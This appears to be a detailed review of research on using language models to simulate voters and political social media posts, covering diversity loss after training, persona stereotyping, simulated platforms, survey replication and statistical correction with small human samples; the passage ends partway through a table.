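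| Version | Example responses | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models and lost most of its diversity immediately. The Instruct version started from the Think version's first stage, then trained on examples from more sources and recovered some diversity before losing it again in preference training. RL-Zero skipped both stages and stayed close to the base model. Because the Instruct version shares part of the Think version's training, this isn't a clean comparison of two datasets, but preference training alone is unlikely to explain the loss of diversity.

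The losses were especially large on contested topics. On PRISM, one of the two sets of tasks about such topics, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity in meaning. Its answers still often contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected several views or just incoherence. The Instruct version's answers contradicted one another less, which looks more like a loss of opinions.

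The answers became more alike in meaning, but their words and phrases stayed just as varied or became more so. A researcher who checked only the wording of synthetic posts could therefore miss that they all make the same point.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, which base models make more often. When Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone, only 38% of the drop in variety remained for one set of programming tasks, while 83% remained for a set of instruction-following tasks. Political posts have no correct answer, so mistakes can't be separated out in the same way, but some of a base model's variety is probably irrelevant or garbled text that no voter would post.

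### Is the loss of variety inevitable?

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that models' answers can be too varied as well as too uniform, and that further training on the right data can correct either error. The paper measures how often two independent answers to the same question agree. If 60% of people support a bill and 40% oppose it, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model's answers support the bill 90% of the time and oppose it otherwise, two of them agree with probability 0.82, about 1.6 times as often.

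The study tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from three large surveys. For three of the models, two answers from the same model agreed 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. On programming problems, the study measured how similar two solutions were. The ratios of model to human similarity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's solutions were more varied than people's. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

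The researchers also proved that the two probabilities of agreement can't differ by more than the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's, measured with natural logarithms. If the divergence is 0.01, they can differ by at most 0.1. Language models therefore need not produce uniformity if they have enough data from the public they're supposed to represent.

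Fine-tuning on too little data can make a model's output too uniform or too varied. This might explain why fine-tuning made some of Pagan and colleagues' base models easier to detect, though neither study tested this explanation.

### Can a different way of sampling restore variety?

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to recover lost variety without further training, which they call verbalized sampling. A researcher asks the model for several responses, each with its probability, instead of just one. After preference training, Tulu 3's poems kept about 67% of the base model's diversity with this method and 24% with an ordinary prompt. Since changing the prompt can recover much of the variety, most of what seems lost in training is still in the model.

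They also tested verbalized sampling using a collection of real conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to a children's charity. When models played the second person, the method brought the distribution of donations closer to the real one. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on such conversations. However, the models still wrote more complex sentences than real people did.

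Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models to list as many answers as possible to simple questions. GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 93% of the possible answers when the prompt asked only for a list, and 87% when it also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with human raters, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories.

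More varied synthetic posts don't necessarily reflect how common each view is. Zhang and colleagues argue that a request for a list tends to produce items in equal proportions. A researcher who asks for five posts about abortion might get five different positions, even if 60% of the public holds one of them and 2% holds another. Asking the model for a probability with each item is meant to fix this, but the probabilities approximate those in the training text. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for naming each US state, they closely followed how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. For political posts, the researcher needs the frequency of each view on a particular platform in a particular week, which could be very different from its frequency in the training text.

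Raising the temperature has a related problem. Answers vary within a party partly because people differ in lasting ways and partly because each person's answers change from day to day. Bang and colleagues compared personas with people in a survey that had asked most of its respondents the same questions again ten days later. Higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid the party line all made Qwen3.8's answers more varied, but mainly by making each persona less consistent. The personas' answers were only 33–59% as stable as people's. If a researcher used such personas to study how a debate changes minds, much of the change would be random.

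### Does safety training suppress hostility?

Gunjan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's safety training suppressed abuse in posts about protests, and that ChatGPT portrayed elections as too adversarial. They did not test the first explanation by changing the safety training.

The closest test is *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), which compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to answer toxic prompts with toxic text. The instruction-tuned versions did so much less often, and the probability of toxicity fell by more than 30% in some cases. Training a model as an assistant therefore reduces hostility, but safety training is only part of that process. The model might also become more polite because its example responses were polite.

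Nudo and colleagues offer a related explanation for why toxicity rose when models saw users' past tweets. They think the added context weakened the models' safety constraints. But the tweets also contained hostile language that the models could copy, as a base model would even without safety constraints. Either effect could explain the rise. To separate them, a researcher could give the same tweets to a base model and its instruction-tuned version and compare the increases in toxicity.

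Safety training probably doesn't explain all of the distortion. Toxicity was among the most useful clues for recognising posts from nearly all of the nine models that Pagan and colleagues tested. Four of the nine were base models, so a model can evidently get the level of hostility wrong without any training as an assistant. None of these studies explains why models would err in one direction for elections and in the other for protests.

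### Do personas invoke stereotypes?

Researchers noticed caricature in simulated personas well before the current models. Michailidis and colleagues describe CoMPosT, a 2023 framework by Cheng and colleagues, as one of the first attempts to measure it. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues built personas from real survey respondents and had them rate political groups. The overall averages resembled people's, but subgroups of personas were more partisan than the real subgroups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued more broadly against replacing human participants with models, saying that models misportray identity groups and flatten the differences within them.

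The strongest evidence that the persona itself is responsible comes from experiments that change only its text. When Michailidis and colleagues removed the statements about love and hate from their personas, the personas' party ratings came into line with the survey. Adding non-political preferences didn't reduce polarisation in their simulations, so a few partisan sentences seem to have much the same influence however much ordinary detail surrounds them.

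The researchers suggest that the distortion comes from salience, meaning that a model treats every statement in a persona as something to act on. A survey respondent may support a party but rarely think about it, whereas mentioning the party in a persona makes it relevant to every post. Even "You never talk about politics" could make politics more prominent. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because the researchers changed which statements appeared, not how much the person cared about them.

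Bang and colleagues instead added information about how people depart from their party. They gave each persona a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and views on particular issues that might be more liberal or conservative than those of similar people. Personas with less interest in politics departed from the party line more often, as political scientists have found among real voters. The researchers drew these traits at random rather than copying them from respondents.

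They then compared the correlations between every pair of questions with those in the human data. For Qwen3.8 on their main survey, the error was 1.68 for the new personas, compared with 1.10 between two samples of people. Ordinary personas had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 once the researchers had made their answers comparably stable. Stereotyping therefore comes partly from a lack of information, because a model given only someone's party and demographics has little else to base its answers on, but the remaining error suggests that there are other causes.

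Among the ordinary personas, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as among people. Matching the share of each party that gave each answer still left the correlations too high. A collection of posts with the equivalent error would depict a public in which anyone who worries about the climate also has the standard Democratic view of everything else.

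### Formal prompts and missing conversations

A prompt can affect a post's style as well as its opinion. Gunjan and colleagues suspected that the formal wording of their prompts affected the *Dobbs* posts, but they didn't test this, for instance by rewriting the prompts in casual language.

Schwager and colleagues provide indirect support. Their models wrote far too much when given only a biography, but examples of other people's replies corrected this. A model seems to need examples to learn what a post looks like, and a description in tidy prose may lead it to write tidy prose. But the experiment compared descriptions with examples, so it can't show what would happen if the wording changed from formal to casual.

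A user's own replies supply context that a description leaves out. Pagan and colleagues attribute some of their models' failures to not having the full conversation, which a human author could see. But their retrieval step added the user's own earlier posts, not the rest of the thread, so it didn't test whether seeing more of the conversation would help. The COVID-19 experiment with Gemini came closer to testing the effect of a discussion's setting. Naming the Reddit community reduced the comments' excessive negativity but did not eliminate it.

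### Whose writing do models learn from?

Taillandier and colleagues point out that training data overrepresent Western and English-speaking writers. They also warn that simulated people may converge on an average persona, but say researchers need to test for this directly instead of inferring it from how a model was built. For posts about US politics, language is probably a smaller problem than the mix of Americans who write online. People who argue about politics online could easily be more partisan than people who don't, and a model would learn mostly from those who do.

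Nudo and colleagues make the stronger claim that pre-training gives extra weight to slogans and other partisan words because these help predict the text around them. They didn't test this, and it doesn't follow from how models are usually trained. The standard method counts the prediction error for every token equally, and the average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. If slogans make up 3% of the text in some context, a model that produced them 30% of the time would have a larger error than one that produced them 3%. Past tweets full of slogans, or later training as an assistant, are more likely reasons for the excess.

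To test this cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on writing from different mixes of people, then compare the publics they simulate. Karouzos and colleagues varied only the data used in later training stages, and all their versions of Olmo 3 shared the same base model.

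## Do many interacting synthetic users behave like a real political network?

Simulated platforms usually divide along party lines and give a few users most of the attention, as real platforms often do. They reproduce finer patterns less reliably, such as which coalition's supporters reply to which, or how rude those replies are. A simulated network can match a real one's structure even if its users don't behave like people. That becomes a problem when researchers use the simulation to predict how people would react to a change in the feed.

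### How a simulated platform runs

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, created 500 users from respondents to the American National Election Studies. A program then repeated a short loop 10,000 times:

1. Pick a user at random.
2. Fill the user's feed with ten posts, five from accounts the user follows and five popular ones from strangers.
3. Give GPT-4o-mini the user's biography along with posts or news headlines, and have it decide whether to post, repost or follow someone.
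4. Add the result to the platform, which changes what other users see next.

Other simulations also store each user's past actions as a memory, or have the model update users' opinions at the end of each simulated day.

Researchers can compare a simulated network's activity, reply patterns, toxicity, clustering and changes of opinion with real data. But they sometimes build some of that data into the simulation. In their simulation of the 2022 Italian election, Composta and colleagues set each user's activity level from real tweet counts, so a realistic amount of posting would be weak evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones.

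A common measure of clustering by party is the E–I index:

E–I = (cross-party ties − same-party ties) / (all ties).

The E–I index runs from −1, when every tie is within a party, to +1, when every tie crosses party lines. The share of cross-party ties is (1 + index) / 2, so an index of −0.84 means that 8% of ties cross party lines.

### Three feeds and six interventions

In their 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5, Törnberg and colleagues got their best results from the bridging feed. The shares below come from their published E–I values.

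| Feed | Average toxicity | Cross-party comments | Cross-party likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Bridging (posts liked by the opposing party) | 0.07 | 66.5% | 41% |

The low contact between parties on the first platform resulted partly from the setup, because the researchers had each user follow 30 others, favouring accounts with similar politics. They compared only one of these outcomes with real data, finding that toxicity on the second platform was about the same as in English-language tweets from the United States. This is weak evidence of realism, since they also note that no major platform relied on such a feed alone. They planned to have people assess the conversations later.

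Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested six changes to a platform, running each five times. They measured how concentrated attention was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 when one user has nearly all of them.

| Change | Result compared with the original platform |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts by time, not popularity | Gini for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51; partisan clustering did not fall |
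| Favour posts with few reposts | Largest following fell from 203 to 132; clustering did not change measurably |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change in any outcome |
| Favour posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | Cross-party ties rose from 8% to 13%; attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted more; the network hardly changed |
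| Hide biographies | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg call the improvements modest, which is fair for partisan clustering. But the chronological feed made attention much more equal and reduced the largest following from 203 to 56. It also strengthened the link between partisanship and influence, though that link was weak to begin with. The correlation between partisanship and follower numbers had been 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation, and in one of the five runs it was 0.01.

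They also conclude that echo chambers and unequal attention can arise without recommendation algorithms. But the original platform filled half of every feed with popular posts from strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. The chronological version is a better test. Its users were just as divided by party, which supports the conclusion about echo chambers. Attention was less unequal, however, which suggests that ranking by popularity caused much of the inequality on the original platform.

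The researchers judged the original platform by whether it reproduced patterns documented in other studies, and didn't try to match data from any particular platform. That is a reasonable test for a deliberately simple model, but it can't show how strongly real users would respond to the six changes.

### How can unrealistic users produce a realistic network?

Two very different kinds of user could produce the 8% of ties that cross party lines on the original platform. In this invented example, loyal users see equal numbers of posts from both parties. They follow the people behind 23% of the posts from their own party and 2% of those from the other, so 8% of their new ties cross party lines. Indifferent users pay no attention to party, but 92% of the posts they see come from their own side, so 8% of their new ties also cross party lines.

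| Users | Cross-party ties now | Cross-party ties if the feed shows both parties equally |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 8% | 8% |
| Indifferent | 8% | 50% |

Under both explanations, the networks look the same until someone changes the feed, so a researcher who checked only the E–I index would have no reason to prefer either one. But one implies that a balanced feed would be useless, and the other implies that it would largely solve the problem.

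GPT-4o-mini may make simulated users too loyal to their party, since it exaggerated the gap between the parties when Michailidis and colleagues gave it personas from the same survey that Larooij and Törnberg used. If Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users had this bias, their simulation would underestimate the effect of showing people posts from the other party. But real partisans may also ignore such posts, so the result could still be right.

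Unequal attention is even easier to reproduce. When a feed favours popular posts, a post with a few early reposts reaches more users and collects more reposts, even if users repost at random.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, synthetic users probably responded to the position of posts for a reason that doesn't apply to people. When two news posts were inserted at random places in a feed of 40, each user engaged with news 0.23 times per step on average. Moving the same posts to the first and third positions raised this to 1.62, about seven times as many. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas GPT-4o-mini received all 40 posts at once, and language models can give text more or less weight depending on where it appears in a long prompt. On the unmodified feed, 70% of all engagements went to the first three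 posts. The researchers therefore advise caution about the size of the effect.

They also compared part of their simulation with an experiment on people, in which Yu and colleagues (2024) had increased the amount of news that YouTube recommended. The comparison divides the rise in news's share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed, both in percentage points:

- two added posts: 6.55 / 4.93 = 1.33;
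- four added posts: 10.98 / 9.86 = 1.11;
- YouTube experiment: 16.29 / 11.99 = 1.36.

These ratios are encouragingly close, but the YouTube experiment measured videos watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. The simulated feeds also didn't respond to what users did, so the comparison doesn't test the feedback between users that distinguishes a platform simulation from a set of separate predictions.

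### Simulations built from real elections

The Italian simulation allows a closer comparison, because Composta and colleagues took their users' coalitions and typical toxicity from real Twitter data. They simulated 100 users for 21 days, using versions of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.2 3B without safety filters. They tested each model with two feeds and two starting networks, one with no ties and one in which everyone followed everyone, and ran each combination ten times.

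They then compared replies among supporters of four coalitions. One test correlated the share of replies that stayed within each coalition in the simulation with the same share in the real data. With Llama 3.2 and the default feed, the median correlation was 0.85. Median correlations for replies between different coalitions were lower, from 0.17 to 0.4. The researchers conclude that the simulation reproduced contact within coalitions fairly well and contact between them less well.

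The evidence for that ranking is weak. The correlations within coalitions are based on only four coalitions, so they must be at least 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and 91% of them were not significant. The correlations between coalitions are based on twelve pairings, so about 0.58 is enough, and about a third of the runs reached significance. The correlations between coalitions may therefore be better evidence of a match, even though they are lower.

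Coalition sizes might explain part of that match. The Right was the largest coalition in both the simulation and the data, so users who replied to people at random would also reply to the Right most often. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the simulated shares were close to the real ones. If the real shares were 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, simulated shares of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% would correlate perfectly with them.

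There is hardly any sign that simulated toxicity matches real toxicity. Between 97% and 98% of the correlations were not significant, compared with about 95% expected if the simulated and real values were unrelated. Composta and colleagues suggest that longer runs and more realistic starting networks might help.

They also studied how opinions changed, but compared the results with a mathematical model instead of real voters. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a person's next opinion is

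s × (weighted average of neighbours' opinions) + (1 − s) × (the person's initial opinion),

where s is the person's susceptibility to influence. Both methods tended to move opinions towards neutral, although the language models' opinions changed in sudden jumps. Agreement between the two doesn't show that Italian voters became more neutral in 2022. In a comparison with real people, HiSim, a simulation of social movements by Mou, Wei and Huang (2024), matched the paths of users' attitudes, according to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*.

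In *Agent-Based Simulations of Online Political Discussions*, Sittar, Münker and colleagues (2025) used real posts to train a model but not to check the simulation's results. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on tweets by members of the German parliament and replies from active users, then simulated 51 users for 30 rounds. The only example post they published is in English and wrongly claims that ten Republican senators voted for the American Rescue Plan, a US spending law.

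Sittar and colleagues conclude that users post and comment more when the model can see earlier conversations, but their counts don't isolate that effect. The busiest runs included earlier conversations but had no limits on users' time and motivation, while both runs without earlier conversations had such limits. Among the runs with limits, users wrote an average of 60 posts when the model saw earlier conversations, compared with 77 and 80 in the two runs where it didn't. The lack of limits may therefore explain why the busiest runs had more activity.

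### Platforms where every user is a model

Language models control all the accounts on Chirper.ai, a platform similar to X. Each account starts with a description of its personality, and the model then chooses when to post, reply or follow. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 32,000 accounts and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024.

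The network resembled human ones in several ways. A few accounts had very many connections, and accounts were 1.91 times as likely to follow others that already posted similar content. But unusually many accounts had between about 10 and 25 connections. The network also lacked a clear small-world structure, in which most people are only a few steps apart even though they belong to tightly connected groups.

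The network was realistic, but the conversation on it was much less like that of a human public. Hostile discussion of humans was the seventh most popular topic, with hashtags such as #KillAllHumans. Of the accounts with an identifiable political leaning, 7,185 were liberal and 943 conservative.

On Chirper.ai, accounts' posts became less similar to the accounts' original descriptions over time, and Hashemi and Macy found that the posts became easier to distinguish from human posts. A simulation that starts with an accurate cross-section of voters may no longer have one after several simulated months.

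Shared interests may not explain who followed whom. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the accounts ran on several models. Accounts that share a model may write alike, which could make them appear to have similar interests.

Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared over 65,000 accounts and 7.7 million posts on Chirper.ai with Mastodon. They examined features such as post length, hashtags, personal disclosures and abuse, and how central each user was in the network. Neither platform specialises in politics, so even a close match would be indirect evidence about an election.

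Comment counts can overstate how much agents talk to one another, so it is worth also checking who answers whom. *Interaction Theater* (2026) covers 800,730 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks in January and February 2026 on Moltbook, another platform for AI agents. Posts averaged more than four comments, but the agents rarely conversed, because 95% of the comments answered the original post and only 5% answered another comment.

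### How much depends on small design choices?

Many simulations have had little testing. In a 2026 review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg found that 15 of 35 studies relied only on subjective judgement to validate their simulations. They also argue that language models make simulated people more realistic but add new sources of error, including cultural bias and sensitivity to the wording of prompts.

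Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured that sensitivity in May. They had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain more by betraying a cooperative partner. The persona always described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. Changing it from a paragraph to a bulleted list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2. The shift was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

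In October, the same researchers extended this work in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They report that switching between the two formats changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, but by 75 points against another copy of itself. One likely reason is that a betrayal in one round provokes another in the next. For DeepSeek, however, interaction made the effect about 9 points smaller.

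Their social-media simulation is closer to political discussion. It had 100 users with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. In each of 15 rounds, every user had a 30% chance of becoming active. Active users saw up to five recent posts from their direct connections, then chose to post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers ran each version 30 times and measured how often users interacted with people who shared their position. They also calculated stance assortativity,

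r = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share),

where the expected share is the proportion of same-stance interactions that random mixing would produce.

The May results for GPT-5.2 depended heavily on the starting network. The researchers built three networks in which each user kept the same number of connections, but the share of connections between like-minded users varied. Same-stance interactions were a minority (46%) in the least clustered network and a majority (54%) in the other two. Assortativity rose from 0.14 to 0.25 and then 0.29 across the three networks.

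The researchers also changed which users had the most connections. When supporters of regulation had the most, 76% of interactions were between users with the same stance, compared with 69% when opponents did. Both figures are far above the 54% from the earlier test, although all these networks had been adjusted to the same moderate range of clustering. Other details of the network may matter even more than who has the most connections, unless the two tests grouped users differently.

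In October, changing only the format of the personas also had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Whether the persona was in prose or bullet points, the model chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but it chose the same person to answer or repost only 55% of the time. Assortativity was 0.194 lower with prose than with bullet points, a larger difference than the 0.145 between the least and most clustered starting networks in May. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the change in assortativity was not significant.

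Some findings changed between May and October. In May, showing GPT-5.2's simulated users ten posts instead of five increased clustering, while making users active more often had no significant effect. In October, the activity change had a significant effect and the feed-size change did not. The May tests didn't correct for the number of comparisons. With 24 comparisons in the social-media simulation, the simplest correction requires a p-value below about 0.002, which neither feed-size result (0.003 and 0.014) meets. The October tests also paired runs with the same random seed, which can make small effects easier to detect.

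Ye and colleagues propose a checklist for such problems. Before running a simulation, researchers state their claim, choose which features to vary and decide what result would count against it. They also separate real social conditions, such as who is connected to whom, from arbitrary choices, such as the format of a persona. If the result depends on a social condition, they should limit the claim to that condition. If it depends on formatting, the claim is more about the program than about society.

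More ambitious claims need more testing. Someone looking for hypotheses needs to show only that a result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model, while someone recommending a new policy needs the most extensive tests. Larooij and Törnberg report that their original platform behaved similarly with versions of Llama and DeepSeek, but their results for the six interventions come only from GPT-4o-mini. Repeating those interventions with other models and persona formats would show whether the small effects depend on the model or format used. Ruling out an error that all the models share would still require an experiment with people.

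## If the totals match, can synthetic posts replace real data?

Synthetic posts usually can't replace real data even when the totals match, because a simulation can get the overall support for a bill right and still be wrong about who supports it. Political scientists mostly want to know who holds which views, and what would change their minds. Surveys are the best place to test simulations on such questions, because researchers can compare each respondent's answers with a model's answers for the same person.

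### How wrong answers add up to the right total

In this invented example, half the public are Democrats and half are Republicans. The table shows the share who support a bill.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Total | Total if 70% are Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 80% | 20% | 50% | 62% |
| Simulation that exaggerates party differences | 95% | 5% | 50% | 68% |
| Simulation that flattens party differences | 65% | 35% | 50% | 56% |

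Both simulations get the total exactly right, although they are 15 points off for each party. The real gap between the parties is 60 points, but a researcher would find a gap of 90 points with one simulation and 30 with the other.

The match also depends on how much each group posts. If Democrats post about the bill more than Republicans, as in the last column, neither simulation matches the real total any more. Errors can cancel across events as well as groups, as they did when Gunjan and colleagues pooled toxicity over nine events.

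### What happens when researchers analyse simulated surveys

The 2024 study of ratings of political groups also tested this. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old, give ratings as 7,530 real survey respondents, each described by traits such as age, education and party. Every average rating was within one standard deviation of the real average, which is a lenient standard because people's ratings vary widely.

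The researchers then ran the same regressions on the real and synthetic ratings. A regression coefficient estimates how much a rating changes with one trait, such as education, when the other traits stay the same. Of the coefficients from the synthetic data, 48% differed significantly from the real ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So for about 15% of all the coefficients, a researcher using the synthetic data would have concluded the reverse of what the real survey showed.

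The researchers also got different distributions of answers when they ran the same prompt in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had updated the model in between. Anyone who had validated the simulation in April would have needed to validate it again after the update.

Newer models may do better at some of this. Ma and Powell report in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* that GPT-4o could recreate the correlations between people's attitudes, even on dissimilar topics. But Bang and colleagues found that opinions were too strongly correlated in newer models' personas, so a model may reproduce which opinions go together and still exaggerate how closely.

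The most extensive recent tests come from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in finding that simulated ones fail, but it publishes its prompts and its errors on individual questions. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to answer for 1,500 of the company's respondents. The model's totals for approval of Donald Trump were off by 4 points on average, while its figures for racial and age groups were off by 8 (a later Verasight report puts the subgroup error at more than 10). For example, 85% of Black respondents disapproved of Trump in the model's answers, compared with 70% in the survey.

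A good match on one question didn't guarantee a good match on another. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) tested four versions of a synthetic sample. The version that added each respondent's voting record and opinion of tariffs to the prompt and switched to GPT-5 came within one point of the survey on voting intentions for Congress, but it was the least accurate of the four on Trump approval. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and found average errors of 12.1 points on political questions and 23.4 on health care.

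*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes the company's most ambitious attempt, made in June 2026. The company built 1,000 simulated citizens from census records, assigned them political views with statistical models trained on about 15,000 survey responses, and had GPT-5.4 answer 16 questions for each. The average error was 6.6 points for the totals, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Using 5,000 simulated citizens instead of 500 reduced the error in the totals by only 0.1 points.

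The simulated Democrats and Republicans were too alike, whereas most studies of personas have found them too far apart. This may be partly because the researchers used separate statistical models to assign each simulated citizen's party, ideology and past vote, which probably produced too many unusual combinations, such as Republicans who had voted for the Democrat in 2024. Such citizens would pull the two parties' averages together whatever the language model did.

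Nearly all election simulations concern the US two-party system, according to *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026). Results from elsewhere are mostly worse. In *United in Diversity?* (2025), von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues had three models predict how 26,000 eligible voters would vote in the 2024 European Parliament elections. The predictions largely failed. Their accuracy varied by country and language, and they needed detailed information about each person's attitudes.

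A study from Chile seems more encouraging. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared several models with 1,482 face-to-face interviews from 2024. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, gave the same answer as the real person 94% of the time when asked about trust in political parties.

But a model could get exactly these scores by giving the same answer for everyone. If 94% of people choose one answer, a model that always chooses it is right 94% of the time. Its average precision, weighted by how common each answer is, would be 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, because the answers it never gives contribute nothing. The published precision is 0.883 for all three models. The models therefore probably gave everyone the same answer, so the simulations couldn't show which Chileans trust parties. On a question about the country's economy, which divided people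 more, the models were right only about half the time.

### What carries over from surveys to posts

As with survey answers, errors in synthetic posts can cancel out, so a collection with the right average tone can still have the wrong tone for each party. Generating more posts won't correct a bias in the model. A developer's update can also change a model's posts as easily as its survey answers.

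The size of the errors in survey answers doesn't apply to posts, because posts can be wrong in more ways. The benchmark also differs, so a persona that is too partisan for a typical voter might be about right for a typical poster.

Skill at simulating surveys may not carry over to social media polls either. Mao, Tao and Wang's *MindVote* tested how well 15 models predicted the results of polls that users had run on Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. Each prediction was scored by its Wasserstein distance from the real votes, with higher scores for closer matches. An equal split among the options scored 0.701 and a fresh sample of real votes 0.972. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.892. Llama 3 70B scored 0.844, but a version of it fine-tuned on survey data scored 0.805.

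The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fine-tuned version started from the base model, while the ordinary one had been trained to follow instructions and was better prepared for a test that required step-by-step reasoning and a structured answer. Only 7% of the polls were in the politics category, and voting in a poll takes less effort than writing a post. Still, the result is a reason to check simulated posts against real ones, even if the same model has done well on surveys.

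### Does the model predict a public or remember it?

A model trained on thousands of polls about Trump's approval rating may simply repeat their results. The June 2026 Verasight results fit this explanation. The smallest errors, of about 2 points, were on Trump approval and voting intentions for Congress, which pollsters ask about constantly. The largest, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after the model was trained. But the model was only 4.6 points off on whether military operations against Iran were a good use of taxpayers' money. It may do reasonably well on a new question when party largely determines the answer.

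*In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a model can anticipate opinion. The researchers used the original GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, before COVID-19 was known. Each prompt began with a statement from a committed liberal or conservative, briefly explained the pandemic, and ended with an unfinished opinion for the model to complete. The prompts covered 49 issues, such as mask mandates and school closures, in 179 wordings, and the researchers ran each wording 500 times for each side.

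A program then scored whether each completion was closer in meaning to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea". The difference between simulated liberals and conservatives was in the same direction as in surveys taken during the pandemic in 84% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-3 can't have memorised these opinions, so this was a real prediction. It also wasn't obvious. The researchers point out that Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and that psychologists associate conservatism with fear of contamination. But someone in 2019 who assumed that liberals would favour government protection and conservatives would favour personal choice would probably also have got most of the issues right.

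The test was also easier than the 84% suggests. It scored only the direction of each gap, so a simulation that made the parties three times as divided as they were would have scored 100%. The prompts described the pandemic as one of the biggest political issues and very controversial, which could have encouraged partisan answers. Some predictions were wrong. For instance, simulated conservatives were more likely than liberals to support requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants.

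Feedbagel's *Scaling LLMs Improves Social Simulation Fidelity in Most Cases* summarises a study of 85 models of different sizes. Performance on most simulation tasks improved rapidly with model size, but forecasting over time and representing less common opinions improved more slowly.

Most tests of synthetic posts use events from before the model's training ended, so they don't separate prediction from memory. ChatGPT's training data almost certainly included a lot of text about the 2020 election, yet the posts it generated for Gunjan and colleagues were still far too negative. It could easily do worse on an event that happened after its training ended.

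A fair test would use posts from after the model's training and compare the model's accuracy with that of a simple forecast, such as that people will post much as they did about the last similar event. If the model is no more accurate than that forecast, its knowledge of politics isn't improving the prediction.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Researchers can use a model's predictions without trusting them, as long as they also have real answers from a small random sample. One way to do this is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model predicts the answers of N people, and the researcher gets real answers from n people chosen at random from the same population. The estimate of the average answer is

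estimate = F_N + (Y_n − F_n),

where F_N is the average prediction for the N people, Y_n is the average real answer in the sample, and F_n is the average prediction for the people in that sample. The part in brackets measures the model's average error and removes it.

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts that 70% of 10,000 users support a bill. A researcher then asks 400 other users and finds that 58% support it, while the model predicted 69% for that group. The model's estimate is therefore about 11 points too high, and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 users is 70 − 11 = 59%.

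With only the 400 real answers, the estimate would have been 58%, so the benefit is mainly in precision. The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(F) / N + Var(Y − F) / n.

The first term is small because predictions are easy to generate, so N can be large. The second depends on how often the model is wrong about individuals. The table shows the 95% margins of error for two models with the same 11-point bias, one that predicts correctly for 85% of people and one that does so for 70%.

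| Method | Model right 85% of the time | Model right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers only | ±4.8 points | ±4.8 points |
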